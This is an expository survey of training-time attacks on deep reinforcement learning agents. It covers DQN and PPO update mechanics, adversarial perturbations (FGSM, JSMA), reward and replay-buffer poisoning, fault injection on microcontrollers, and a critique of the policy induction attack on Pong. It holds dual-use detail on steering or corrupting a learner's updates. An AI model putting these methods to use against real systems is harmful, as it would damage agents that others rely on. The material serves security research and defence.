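# Attacks that exploit predictable updates in deep reinforcement learning training

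## How deep reinforcement learners update themselves and where an attacker can interfere

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error and stores what it learns in a neural network. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the network's parameters to collect more reward in future. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Atari games and Go, control robots and drive. Each change to the parameters is called an update, and the program computes it from its current parameters, some data and some random numbers.

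The rule behind these updates is usually public, and the training data often come from an environment that other people can alter. An attacker who can predict how the parameters will change may therefore be able to alter the data so that the program learns the wrong behaviour. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes one such scheme, the policy induction attack, which perturbs the images that a game-playing program receives while it is still learning. It is not obvious how much attacks of this kind depend on predicting the updates and how much on the ability to alter data, since an attacker who can rewrite every reward has little need to predict them.

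### States, rewards and the Q-learning update

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the learner takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. The learner chooses actions using a policy, which assigns to each state either a single action or a probability for each available action.

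The learner seeks a policy that maximises the sum of discounted future rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. In many tasks the learner sees only an observation of the state, such as a screen image or a camera reading. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, treats this partially observed setting as the general case. The setting suits a discussion of security because an attacker can exploit the difference between the state and the observation.

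Many algorithms learn a policy by way of the action-value function, Q(s, a), which is the discounted reward that the learner can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The best policy then picks the action with the highest Q in each state. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning turns this identity into an update. After each transition the learner computes

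Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the current estimate for moving right in some state is 2.0. The learner moves right, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state where its best estimate is 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, and with α = 0.1, the new estimate is 2.17. If an attacker changes the reward from 1 to −1, the target drops to 1.7 and the estimate falls to 1.97, so the learner lowers an estimate that it should have raised. If the attacker instead alters the observation of the next state so that the learner's best estimate there is 6.0, the target becomes 6.4 and the estimate rises to 2.44. The learner computes the update correctly in all three cases, and only the inputs differ. Attacking the observation requires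 some knowledge of how the learner will value the altered input, while attacking the reward requires less.

### The deep Q-network

A table of Q-values is hopeless when the states are screen images, because almost no image occurs twice. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network that takes in the last four frames of a game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and puts out one Q-value for each action. They called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. The version that most of the security literature attacks adds a second network and repeats the following loop:

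1. The learner picks an action by the ε-greedy rule: with probability ε it acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then held it there.
2. It carries out the action and stores the resulting transition in a buffer, the replay memory, which held the most recent million frames in the Atari experiments.
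3. It draws a random batch of stored transitions, 32 in those experiments.
4. For each transition in the batch it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), where Q̂ is the second network, called the target network. If the game ended at that step, the target is just r.
5. It takes one gradient step on the squared loss (y − Q(s, a))², which moves the parameters θ of the main network so as to bring Q(s, a) closer to y.
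6. Every c steps it copies θ into the target network, whose parameters θ⁻ stay fixed until the next copy. The number c is the synchronization interval.

Step 5, the update, follows the same logic as the table-based rule. But all the Q-values share the same parameters, so a correction meant for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

The buffer in step 2, known as experience replay, breaks up the correlation between training samples by drawing old transitions at random. This helps because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, whereas the standard methods for training neural networks assume independent samples. Mnih and colleagues gave two further reasons for using replay. First, it reuses data. A loop that stores one transition and draws 32 at every step will draw each transition about 32 times on average before the buffer overwrites it. Second, by averaging over many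 past policies, it damps the feedback loop in which a learner's current policy determines the data it collects next. Without replay, if the policy favors moving left, samples from the left-hand side dominate the training data, and if it switches to favoring right, samples from the right-hand side dominate instead.

A learner can also replay some transitions more often than others instead of sampling them uniformly. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduces a method of the same name for doing this, and reports that a DQN using it outperformed one with uniform sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games. The sampling rule matters to an attacker because it determines which transitions are used in a given update.

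The target network addresses a different problem. Q-learning targets come from the learner's own estimates, so each update also changes the target for the next one, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where the correct answers exist before training starts. The 2013 algorithm computed its targets with the current parameters and did not correct for this. Behzadan and Munir explain that slight changes in Q-values can abruptly change the policy and cause oscillations, which the later target network reduces by holding the target parameters fixed between copies. DQN also clips rewards to the range from −1 to +1 to keep the gradients manageable. This limits how far a single falsified reward can move a target, provided that the learner clips after the tampering.

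### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods train a network to output action probabilities directly, rather than deriving a policy from Q-values. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, in proportion to an estimate of how much better (the advantage). The most widely used example is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy to collect fresh transitions, trains on them for a few passes, then collects again with the new policy. To stop those passes from changing the policy too much, it compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result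 gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no restraint. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular methods that learn from their own current behaviour, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the background method. PPO has no long-lived buffer and no target network. A corrupted transition is used only in the few passes over its own set, but its effect on the parameters remains, and the altered policy collects the next set.

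### Adversarial examples and transferability

An attacker can falsify a reward by changing one number, but falsifying an observation usefully is harder, because an image has thousands of pixels and the attacker wants a particular effect on the network's output, often without a visible change. For this, attackers can use adversarial examples, which come from research on image classifiers. These are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a network gets them wrong. The goal of an untargeted attack is any error, while the goal of a targeted attack is one chosen wrong output. Steering a learner towards a specific behaviour generally requires a targeted attack.

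Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how the network's loss J responds to each pixel and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the perturbation that the attacker adds to the image x, y is the correct answer, and ε (not the exploration rate) is the maximum change to any one pixel. They attribute FGSM's success to networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, so tiny changes add up when n is large, and an Atari DQN takes 28,224 pixel values as input. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, FGSM raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9 per cent.

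*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input, ranks the inputs by how strongly they push the network towards a chosen wrong answer, and changes the highest-ranked ones. The attack produced the chosen answer in 97 per cent of cases while changing about 4 per cent of the pixels.

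Both methods need the network's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can often use a replica instead, because an input that fools one network tends to fool others that perform the same task, a property called transferability. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five neural networks on separate portions of a set of handwritten digits. At least 49 per cent of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another. Transfer between different kinds of model varied widely. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.8 and 38 per cent of the examples made for other kinds of model. The researchers also used 800 queries to train a stand-in for a commercial classifier hosted by Amazon, and the original misclassified 96 per cent of the examples they made with the stand-in.

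Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They attacked already trained policies for four Atari games, using policies trained with DQN and two policy-gradient algorithms, TRPO and A3C. In many cases, an FGSM perturbation of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image, cut the score by half or more. The DQN policies were the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also lowered scores, though less than those computed with the victim's own parameters. The effect was weaker still when the separate policy was trained with a different algorithm.

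All of these measurements are of networks that had finished training. An attack during training has a stricter requirement, because the replica must resemble the victim when the altered observation enters an update, while both networks are still changing.

### Points of interference

Everything that an update takes from the outside world passes through the transition, so the ways in correspond roughly to its parts.

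| Point of interference | What the attacker does | How the change reaches the update |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Alters the sensor reading, or the surroundings behind it | The learner evaluates the wrong s or s′ |
| Reward | Alters r | The target shifts directly |
| Action | Makes the machinery carry out a different action from the one chosen | The learner credits its chosen action with another action's results |
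| Stored memory | Inserts or rewrites transitions in the replay buffer | Any part of the record may be false, in every batch that includes it |

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, illustrate the list of targets with a self-driving car. An attacker might rearrange obstacles on the road, blind the cameras with lasers, or exploit a software flaw to reach the replay memory. If the reward depends on the distance to a destination, false GPS signals corrupt the reward. They count the environment and the sensors as separate targets, which matters in practice because moving an obstacle does not require real-time access to the learner. Most published attacks do require it because they perturb the observation, as *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out. Wu and colleagues add the policy itself to the list, and *Diffusion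 Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work on poisoning the model's parameters directly. An attacker with that much access can write in the desired behaviour and does not need to predict the next update.

In most threat models, the attacker can do much less. In the policy induction attack, the attacker can change a game's pixels by a limited amount but cannot change its score. Other threat models limit how many pixels the attacker can change per frame, or what share of frames the attacker can change. Prediction matters more under these limits, because an attacker who can make fewer changes needs each one to have a larger effect.

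Attacks also differ in timing. The US standards agency's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) separates training-time attacks, or poisoning, from attacks on a deployed model. A test-time attack makes a finished policy act badly while the interference lasts but does not change the policy. A training-time attack changes the policy the agent learns, so the damage can continue after the attacker is gone. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and later activates it with a trigger in the input.

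Poisoning is also harder to detect in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. The usual defence in supervised learning looks for a shift in the distribution of the training data, but as Behzadan and Munir note, a reinforcement learner constantly shifts its own distribution by exploring.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the learner's current parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot. These labels are broad. In one of the black-box settings of Huang and colleagues, the attacker knows the game, the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, and lacks only the random starting values. NIST would call an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters "gray-box". An attacker needs to read a finished policy's parameters only once, because they no longer change. During training, each update makes the last reading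 slightly more out of date, so the attacker has to keep reading the parameters or predict how they will change.

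## What makes a training update predictable

A training update is a calculation, so anyone who has all of its inputs can work out the result. An attacker usually has only some of them, and how much the attacker can predict depends on which ones are missing. A deep Q-network's update has several inputs besides the parameters of the main network.

### The learner as a state and a rule

Four things carry over from one step of a DQN's training to the next: the parameters θ of the main network, the parameters θ⁻ of the target network, the contents D of the replay buffer, and the memory m of the optimizer. The optimizer is the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, and it often keeps running averages of past gradients. Together these make up the learner's state, x = (θ, θ⁻, D, m). A step of training takes the state to the next one by a fixed rule F:

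xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, zₜ, ωₜ).

Here zₜ is the transition the learner has just recorded, and ωₜ denotes the random numbers it draws to pick a batch. The random numbers used for exploration act slightly earlier, by affecting the action and therefore zₜ. Most attackers replace zₜ with an altered version.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, used the same notation for simpler learners, in which the next model depends only on the current model and one data point. Their learners draw no random numbers, and the data arrive independently of what the model does. Neither simplification holds for a DQN. Its actions affect which transitions it sees, so forecasting several steps ahead requires predicting the data as well as the parameters. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) notes that the attacker's earlier interference also changes the states to be forecast.

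An update is predictable to an outside attacker if they can forecast its result well enough to choose an input that steers it. The attacker might try to forecast the exact next update, the average update, or the policy that training will settle on.

Predicting the exact next update requires knowing all of x, z and ω. An attacker can realistically know all three in table-based Q-learning without replay, because the learner uses each transition immediately and draws no random numbers after recording it. An attacker who can read the table and see the transition can compute the new estimate exactly before altering anything. If the learner instead draws batches of 32 from a million stored transitions, the attacker also needs to know which of more than 10¹⁵⁶ possible batches it will draw.

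The average update is the mean of all the possible next updates, weighted by their probabilities. An attacker needs the learner's state and the relevant probabilities to forecast it, but not the outcomes of the random draws. With uniform sampling and plain gradient descent, the average over all batches is the step the learner would take if it trained on the whole buffer at once.

Predicting the policy that the learner settles on can require much less information than predicting each update. Suppose a one-step task has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and an attacker always subtracts 0.6 from the first reward and adds 0.6 to the second. The learner's estimates settle at 0.4 and 0.6, so it ends up preferring the worse action. The attacker can predict this without knowing the initial estimates, the step size or any of the random draws, but cannot predict how long it will take. Table-based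 Q-learning also behaves this way in longer tasks, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, would class the attack in this example as non-adaptive, because the change to the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. In an adaptive attack, the change also depends on the learner's current estimates. An adaptive attacker could, for instance, make large changes to the reward until the estimates are in the order the attacker wants, then stop. An attack need not be adaptive to rely on a forecast of where training ends, and an adaptive attack may consider only the current update.

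### Forecasting, observing and controlling

A white-box attacker can read the learner's parameters and so knows its current state xₜ, but can't fully predict its future updates. In the threat model for adaptive reward poisoning, the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm "except for their future randomness". The next batch, the next exploratory action and the environment's next response remain uncertain, and this uncertainty accumulates with every step that the attacker tries to look ahead.

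Being able to control an update is different from being able to predict it. In the earlier Q-learning example, changing a reward from 1 to −1 at a step size of 0.1 lowered the new estimate by 0.2, whatever the learner's estimates were. An attacker who only wants to lower an estimate can therefore do so without knowing its value. A forecast helps the attacker decide how much to change the reward, for instance so that one action's estimate ends up just above another's. Conversely, an attacker might know exactly which batch a DQN will draw next and still be unable to affect that update, because the attacker can alter only the newest transition, which has a 32-in-a-million chance of being in the batch.

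An experiment by Zhang, Zhu and Lessard gives some idea of how much forecasting helps an attacker. The learner was a clustering algorithm that tracked the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1. The attacker wanted it to place them at −3 and +3, and was penalised for both the learner's distance from that goal and the size of each alteration. The table gives the total discounted penalty over 500 steps.

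| Attacker | What it uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3,643 |
| Greedy | The exact result of the next update | 3,372 |
| Planning | A 100-step plan, on data sampled from an estimated distribution | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | All the future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker could predict one update perfectly but gained little from it. It kept its immediate penalty low, and its alterations were too small to move the centres to the goal. The planning attacker made large, heavily penalised alterations early on and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. Knowing the actual future data, as the clairvoyant attacker did, would have reduced its penalty by less than 1 per cent. On ten real data sets, the planner matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven where it could look 80 steps ahead, but fell short on the three where computing time limited it to 20 steps.

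A rough forecast over many steps was far more useful to the attacker than an exact forecast of one step. The margin may not be the same for a DQN, because these learners were simple and the attacker could read the model at every step.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also prove that the planner's disadvantage grows at most in proportion to the error in its estimated distribution. But at a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is useful only if the total error is below about 0.01, so the evidence comes mainly from the experiments.

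### What the target network fixes

For a stored transition, the DQN target y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) is constant between synchronizations of the target network Q̂, because r and s′ are already in the buffer and the parameters of Q̂ do not change.

Suppose that a table entry starts at 0, that its target is 1 and that the step size is 0.1. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the entry goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. After k updates it stands at

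Qₖ = y − (1 − α)ᵏ (y − Q₀),

which gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, after ten. If a rival action has a value of 0.6, an attacker can work out in advance that this one will overtake it on the ninth update.

Without a target network, the attacker would also have to forecast the learner's estimates for the next state. Suppose training on other transitions raises the highest of these estimates by 0.05 between updates. With γ = 0.9, the target then rises by 0.045 each time, and the entry reaches about 0.81 after ten updates instead of 0.65.

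The calculation is simpler than what happens in a real DQN. When the buffer holds a million transitions, a given one comes up only about once in 31,000 steps, and the network uses the same parameters for every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) uses the term churn for the unexpected changes that each batch causes in the network's outputs for states outside the batch. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in a typical DQN on Atari games, the preferred action changes in a large fraction of states within a few updates. An attacker can therefore use a frozen target to predict where the learner is heading on one transition, but can predict little about which action it will prefer in other states a few updates later.

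The uncertainty also returns at the next synchronization, when the target network copies the main network's parameters after c random batches. An attacker who knows c can predict when the targets will jump but not by how much. Behzadan and Munir therefore assume that their attacker has an estimate of how often the target network changes.

Many later algorithms replace the periodic copy with gradual averaging. After every step they set θ⁻ to (1 − τ)θ⁻ + τθ, where τ is a small number such as 0.001, so the targets change slightly each time. At that value, newer parameters make up about 1 per cent of the average after ten steps and about 63 per cent after 1,000. With a periodic copy every 1,000 steps, an attacker who has just seen a synchronization knows the targets exactly until the next one, and then has to start again. With averaging, the attacker has no schedule to discover, and the forecast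 is slightly wrong from the start and gradually gets worse.

### Exploration and other sources of chance

A DQN explores less as training goes on, which makes its individual actions easier to predict. With three available actions, as in the version of Pong that Behzadan and Munir used, the learner takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε + ε/3. This probability rises from one in three at the start, when ε = 1, to about 93 per cent once ε has fallen to 0.1. Even then, the chance that ten consecutive actions all match the learner's preferences is only about 50 per cent. Behzadan and Munir say their attack relies on this decline in random actions.

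The average update is easier to predict while the exploration rate ε is 1, because the learner's actions do not depend on its parameters and an attacker who knows the environment can work out the mix of data it will collect. As ε falls, that mix depends increasingly on the policy, so the attacker has to forecast the policy too.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, controlled every source of chance in a DQN that they trained on the Atari game Breakout. Five runs with the same random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator) produced identical results. In principle, an attacker with the seeds, the code and the environment could forecast every update by running a copy. The copy would also need matching hardware and software, because the same program produced a different learning curve on a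 second machine.

They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. The standard deviation of the final score, as a share of its mean, was 43.6 per cent for the initial parameters, 37.7 per cent for a randomized environment, 16.9 per cent for exploration, 12.4 per cent for rounding differences on the graphics processor and 6.7 per cent for the choice of batches. The ranking is rough, since the figure for batches rises to 21.5 per cent when each run's best score is used instead of its last. The figures measure how far whole training runs drift apart, so they are only indirect evidence of how predictable the next update is.

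The speed at which the runs diverged is more useful to an attacker. Learners that differed only in rounding had the same experiences for tens of thousands of steps before they began to choose different actions, while those in the randomized environment diverged almost immediately. Initial parameters are a special case because a white-box attacker needs to read them only once, whereas the learner draws new batches at every step. A black-box attacker who trains a replica cannot read them, and Behzadan and Munir note that even similar networks trained on the same observations end up with different weights. Designers can also add randomness on purpose, as in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018), which adds noise to the parameters.

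### Whether replay and target networks make updates predictable

Replay and target networks both make training steadier, but whether they make updates predictable depends on the kind of forecast.

| Part of the learner | Exact next update | Average update | Settled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | Easier until the next copy | Easier until the next copy | Little direct effect |
| Random batches from replay | Harder without the seed | Easier, as the buffer changes slowly | Little direct effect |
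| Shrinking exploration | Easier if the attacker knows the Q-values | Harder, as the data come to depend on the policy | Harder if some actions go untried |
| Random initial parameters | Harder until the attacker reads them | Harder until the attacker reads them | No effect in a table, possibly some in a network |
| Random environment | Harder | Harder unless the attacker knows the probabilities | Little effect if the attacker knows the probabilities |

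The target network fixes the targets for the next update, but replay hides which transitions the learner will use, so an attacker without the random seed cannot predict the exact update.

Training updates are most predictable on average. A replay buffer of a million transitions gains one per step, so 10,000 steps replace only 1 per cent of it, and the attacker can treat its contents as nearly fixed. Replay also keeps individual updates closer to the average. Huang and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the variance of Q-learning updates, and averaging over 32 independent draws cuts the standard deviation to about 18 per cent of that for a single draw. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) relies on this kind of forecast when it explains that an attack's effect depends on how much of the buffer the attacker has altered. The forecast is good only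 for a limited time, since the main network keeps changing and the targets jump when it is next copied to the target network.

The claim is mostly irrelevant to the policy that training settles on. In table-based Q-learning, the final values solve the Bellman equation for the rewards the learner receives, and neither device appears in that equation. In a deep network, the two devices may determine whether training settles at all.

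Some evidence suggests that averages can remain predictable for much longer, though it comes from language models and policy-gradient methods. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the main direction of parameter change grew almost in a straight line during training, and forecast its later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5 per cent. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similarly close straight-line fit for most blocks of parameters. But *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) used ten checkpoints to forecast the next five and found that more than half of the parameter updates did not follow the line well. Part of the disagreement may arise because fitting a line to existing checkpoints is different from extending it to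 new ones. All three projects were meant to speed up training and had full access to the saved parameters. Their results may not carry over to a DQN, with its jumping targets and rapid churn.

### Forecasting when an update happens

An attacker may be able to predict when a learner will compute an update without knowing what the update will be. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that depend on this timing. They ran five kinds of Q-learning on a microcontroller, including a table-based version, a linear version and a small DQN, and briefly disturbed the chip's power supply or clock while it was learning or choosing an action. Their attacker has physical access to the device and knows the program but not the learned parameters.

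The disturbances could do lasting damage. In a search for ones that would disrupt the DQN's weight update, about 31 per cent of the trials changed the stored weights, and the most damaging turned all 340 weights into "not a number", the code for an undefined result. In a simulated traffic-light controller that used a table, a single infinite value raised the accumulated waiting time about 148-fold. The controller did not recover for the rest of a 100-episode run, even though the disturbances had stopped.

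An infinite or undefined value overrides whatever the update would have produced, so the attacker does not need to know the batch, the target or the current estimates. The attacker does need to hit the right moment, which the experiment made easier because the researchers had the program send a signal around the calculation they wanted to disturb. They acknowledge that an unmodified device would not send this signal. A real attacker would have to infer the timing from something observable, such as the device's communications, and practise on an identical device first.

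The linear version's timing also varies, because it calculates its values instead of looking them up, and the calculation takes longer in some states than in others. This made its later stages harder to hit with a fault. The results come from one type of chip, the researchers' own programs and small tasks. The faults mostly wrecked the policy without steering it towards one the attacker chose. In terms of the rule F, such an attacker leaves the transition zₜ alone and corrupts the new state xₜ₊₁ directly, so randomizing the batches would not stop the attack.

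## The policy induction attack on deep Q-networks

Behzadan and Munir's policy induction attack was the first attempt to make a deep Q-network learn a policy chosen by an attacker. The attacker trains a replica of the network alongside it, uses the replica to estimate how the network will respond to each new frame, and alters the frame so that the attacker's preferred action looks best. The attacked network did badly at Pong, but the argument that it would also learn the attacker's policy has a gap, and the experiment did not isolate how much the replica's forecasts contributed.

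### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker watches the learner's transitions as they happen but cannot read its parameters. Behzadan and Munir assume that the attacker knows the input format and the reward function, and has an estimate of the synchronization interval c. They suggest that an attacker who did not know the reward function could estimate it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an agent's behaviour. The attacker does not know the network's exact architecture but can guess at it from the type of input, since networks that process images are usually convolutional.

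The attacker can change only what the learner observes. In a video game, the attacker can change any pixel on the screen, within a fixed limit for each state. In a physical setting, the attacker might move objects or shine a laser pointer at part of the scene. The attacker must make the change before the learner sees the new state, either by predicting that state, working faster than the learner takes in observations, or delaying the observation. The Pong experiment used eight frames per second, so an attacker who waits for each frame has 125 milliseconds to alter it.

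The method also requires a copy of the game, because the attacker trains a policy on it in advance. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey describes the attack again and assumes that the attacker has complete access to the training environment and knows the training algorithm and architecture. This is much more than the "minimal a priori information" of the original paper, and it makes the attack gray-box.

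### The two phases of the attack

Before the learner starts training, the attacker prepares two DQNs. It trains the first on its own reward function, which yields the target policy π_adv. The second, the replica, starts with random parameters. Like the learner, the replica has a main network, Q′, and a target network, Q̂′.

Behzadan and Munir call this the initialization phase. The exploitation phase runs in step with the learner's training and repeats the following loop:

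1. The attacker records the state s, the learner's action a, the reward r and the next state s′, before the learner has seen s′.
2. If the game has not ended, the attacker looks up the action that π_adv would take in s′.
3. The attacker uses a method such as FGSM or JSMA on Q̂′ to find a small alteration δ that gives this action the highest value in the altered state s′ + δ.
4. The attacker takes one gradient step on the replica, moving Q′(s, a) towards r + γ max Q̂′(s′ + δ, a′).
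5. The attacker shows s′ + δ to the learner in place of s′.
6. Every c steps, the attacker copies the parameters of Q′ into Q̂′.

The printed algorithm differs from this in two ways that look like mistakes. It leaves the discount factor γ out of the target in step 4, although the learner in the experiment used γ = 0.99. A point won 60 steps from now is worth about 0.55 to that learner but would be worth 1 to a replica trained without discounting. The algorithm also adds δ to the next state and then adds it again in computing the target, so the replica would evaluate s′ + 2δ while the learner receives s′ + δ. The paper does not say whether the code used in the experiment had the same mistakes.

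Even with both formulas corrected, the replica would not follow the learner exactly. In the algorithm as printed, the replica trains once on each transition, in order, while the learner trains on random batches from its memory. The attack therefore relies on the two networks learning to respond similarly, even though their parameters differ.

### The Pong experiments

The learner's input was four consecutive greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels, and it could move its paddle up, move it down or leave it where it was. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play continued. The opponent followed simple hand-written rules. Without an attack, the learner reached a winning average of 51 per cent after about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, and exceeded 80 per cent after two weeks.

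Behzadan and Munir first checked that a DQN can be fooled while it is still training. At regular intervals they took the learner's target network and drew 100 pairs of consecutive states from its replay memory. For each pair they picked a random action other than the network's preferred one, and tried to alter the second state to make that random action the network's choice. They tested two white-box attacks, JSMA and FGSM. JSMA succeeded every time. The success rate of FGSM, with a fixed limit on the size of the alteration, fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training.

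They then trained a second network with a similar architecture on the same replay memory and gave it the altered states. More than 70 per cent of the alterations affected it too. That is encouraging for an attacker who has to rely on a replica, although a replica trained on a different stream of data might do worse. It is unclear whether "affected" means that the second network chose the intended action or just a different action from before. Pong offers only two wrong actions in any state, so an alteration that made the second network choose a wrong action at random would produce the intended one about half the time.

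In the full attack, the attacker's reward was the negative of the game's, so π_adv was a policy for losing. The attacker trained a replica on the learner's observations and used JSMA to alter the learner's input at every step. The attacked learner's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked learner and stayed there. Behzadan and Munir (2017) also describe this experiment in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems*, where they report that the two rewards diverged at 12 epochs. They convert this into a "vulnerability" of 1/12, or 0.083, a figure that depends on how long an epoch is. Their 2018 survey describes the result more strongly, saying that the learner reached an "always-losing policy" in almost as many steps as normal training needs to reach its best performance.

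### Whether an altered frame teaches the attacker's action

Behzadan and Munir argue that if the altered state makes the target network assign the highest value to the attacker's action, the update will move the learner towards that action. But the Q-learning target, y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), includes only the largest value in the next state, not which action had it.

Suppose the learner has just moved up, no one has scored, and the attacker wants it to move down next. The table shows values that the learner's target network might give to the next state, and the target that each produces when γ = 0.99.

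| Next state | Up | Stay | Down | Target for the move just made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.495 |
| Altered, with the values of up and down swapped | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Altered, with the other two values pushed below down | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| Altered, with only the value of down raised | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.891 |

All three alterations meet the requirement of the attacker's method, because each makes down the preferred action. Swapping the values has no effect on the update. Lowering the other two values reduces the learner's estimate for the upward move it has just made in the previous state. Raising the value of down increases that estimate, even if the attacker wanted the learner to move down in the previous state too. None of these updates directly trains the learner to move down in the new state.

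The mistake may come from the way the paper writes the loss. It describes training as minimising the squared error over actions, whereas gradient descent minimises it over the network's parameters. The paper then says that the learner will come to treat the action with the smallest error as optimal. But a small error only means that the estimate is close to its target. An action whose estimate and target are both −0.8 has no error, and it may still be the worst action available.

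The attack can teach an action only if the learner takes it and stores the result. The altered state can cause this because the learner also uses it to choose its next move. If the alteration fools the main network as well as the target network, the learner moves down, the game responds to the ball's real position, and the replay memory stores the altered state with the downward move and its result. The 2018 account describes this route more clearly, stating that the altered inputs are meant to make the learner perform the action that π_adv dictates.

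How often the attack induces the intended action depends on how much the learner explores. At the start of training, the learner acts entirely at random and takes that action one time in three. If 70 per cent of alterations produce the intended action when the learner acts on its estimates, it will take that action about 66 per cent of the time once the exploration rate has fallen to 0.1. The 70 and 66 per cent figures overstate the attack's success if some of the transfers counted in the experiment led to the other wrong action.

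Storing the result may not help the attacker either. If moving down makes the learner miss the ball and the miss ends the game, the target for that move is −1, and the attacker cannot change that target because it has no control over the score. The learner's estimate for moving down in the altered state then falls. To make the learner prefer losing moves, the attacker has to outweigh the true rewards by making the states that follow those moves look valuable and the states that follow other moves look poor.

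For example, suppose the best value in the next state is −0.5 after moving down and 0.5 after moving up, with no immediate reward for either. If the attacker altered the two next states so that their best values became 0.3 after moving down and 0.2 after moving up, the learner would come to prefer moving down. To do this, the attacker must choose each alteration according to the action the learner has just taken. The published loop bases each alteration only on the next state and the action that π_adv would take there. It may sometimes shift the values in the right direction, but it isn't designed to.

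The drop in score has two simpler explanations than the learner acquiring π_adv. The learner was acting on misleading frames, so it would have lost points whatever it had learned. Its memory was also filling up with altered states and with targets computed from them, which could have stopped it from learning to play well.

### What the experiment leaves open

Losing at Pong was an unfortunate choice of target policy, because a learner that has learned nothing also loses. Huang and colleagues described the attack as an attempt to keep the agent from "learning anything meaningful", which is a much weaker aim than teaching it a chosen policy. With a more distinctive target, such as keeping the paddle at the top of the screen, the experimenters could have distinguished teaching the policy from preventing learning by counting how often the learner's actions matched the target.

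The paper also reports the attacked learner's reward only while the attack was running. If the learner had kept losing after the frames returned to normal, that would have suggested the attack had damaged its policy. Without such a test, some or all of the drop in reward could be temporary, as in a test-time attack.

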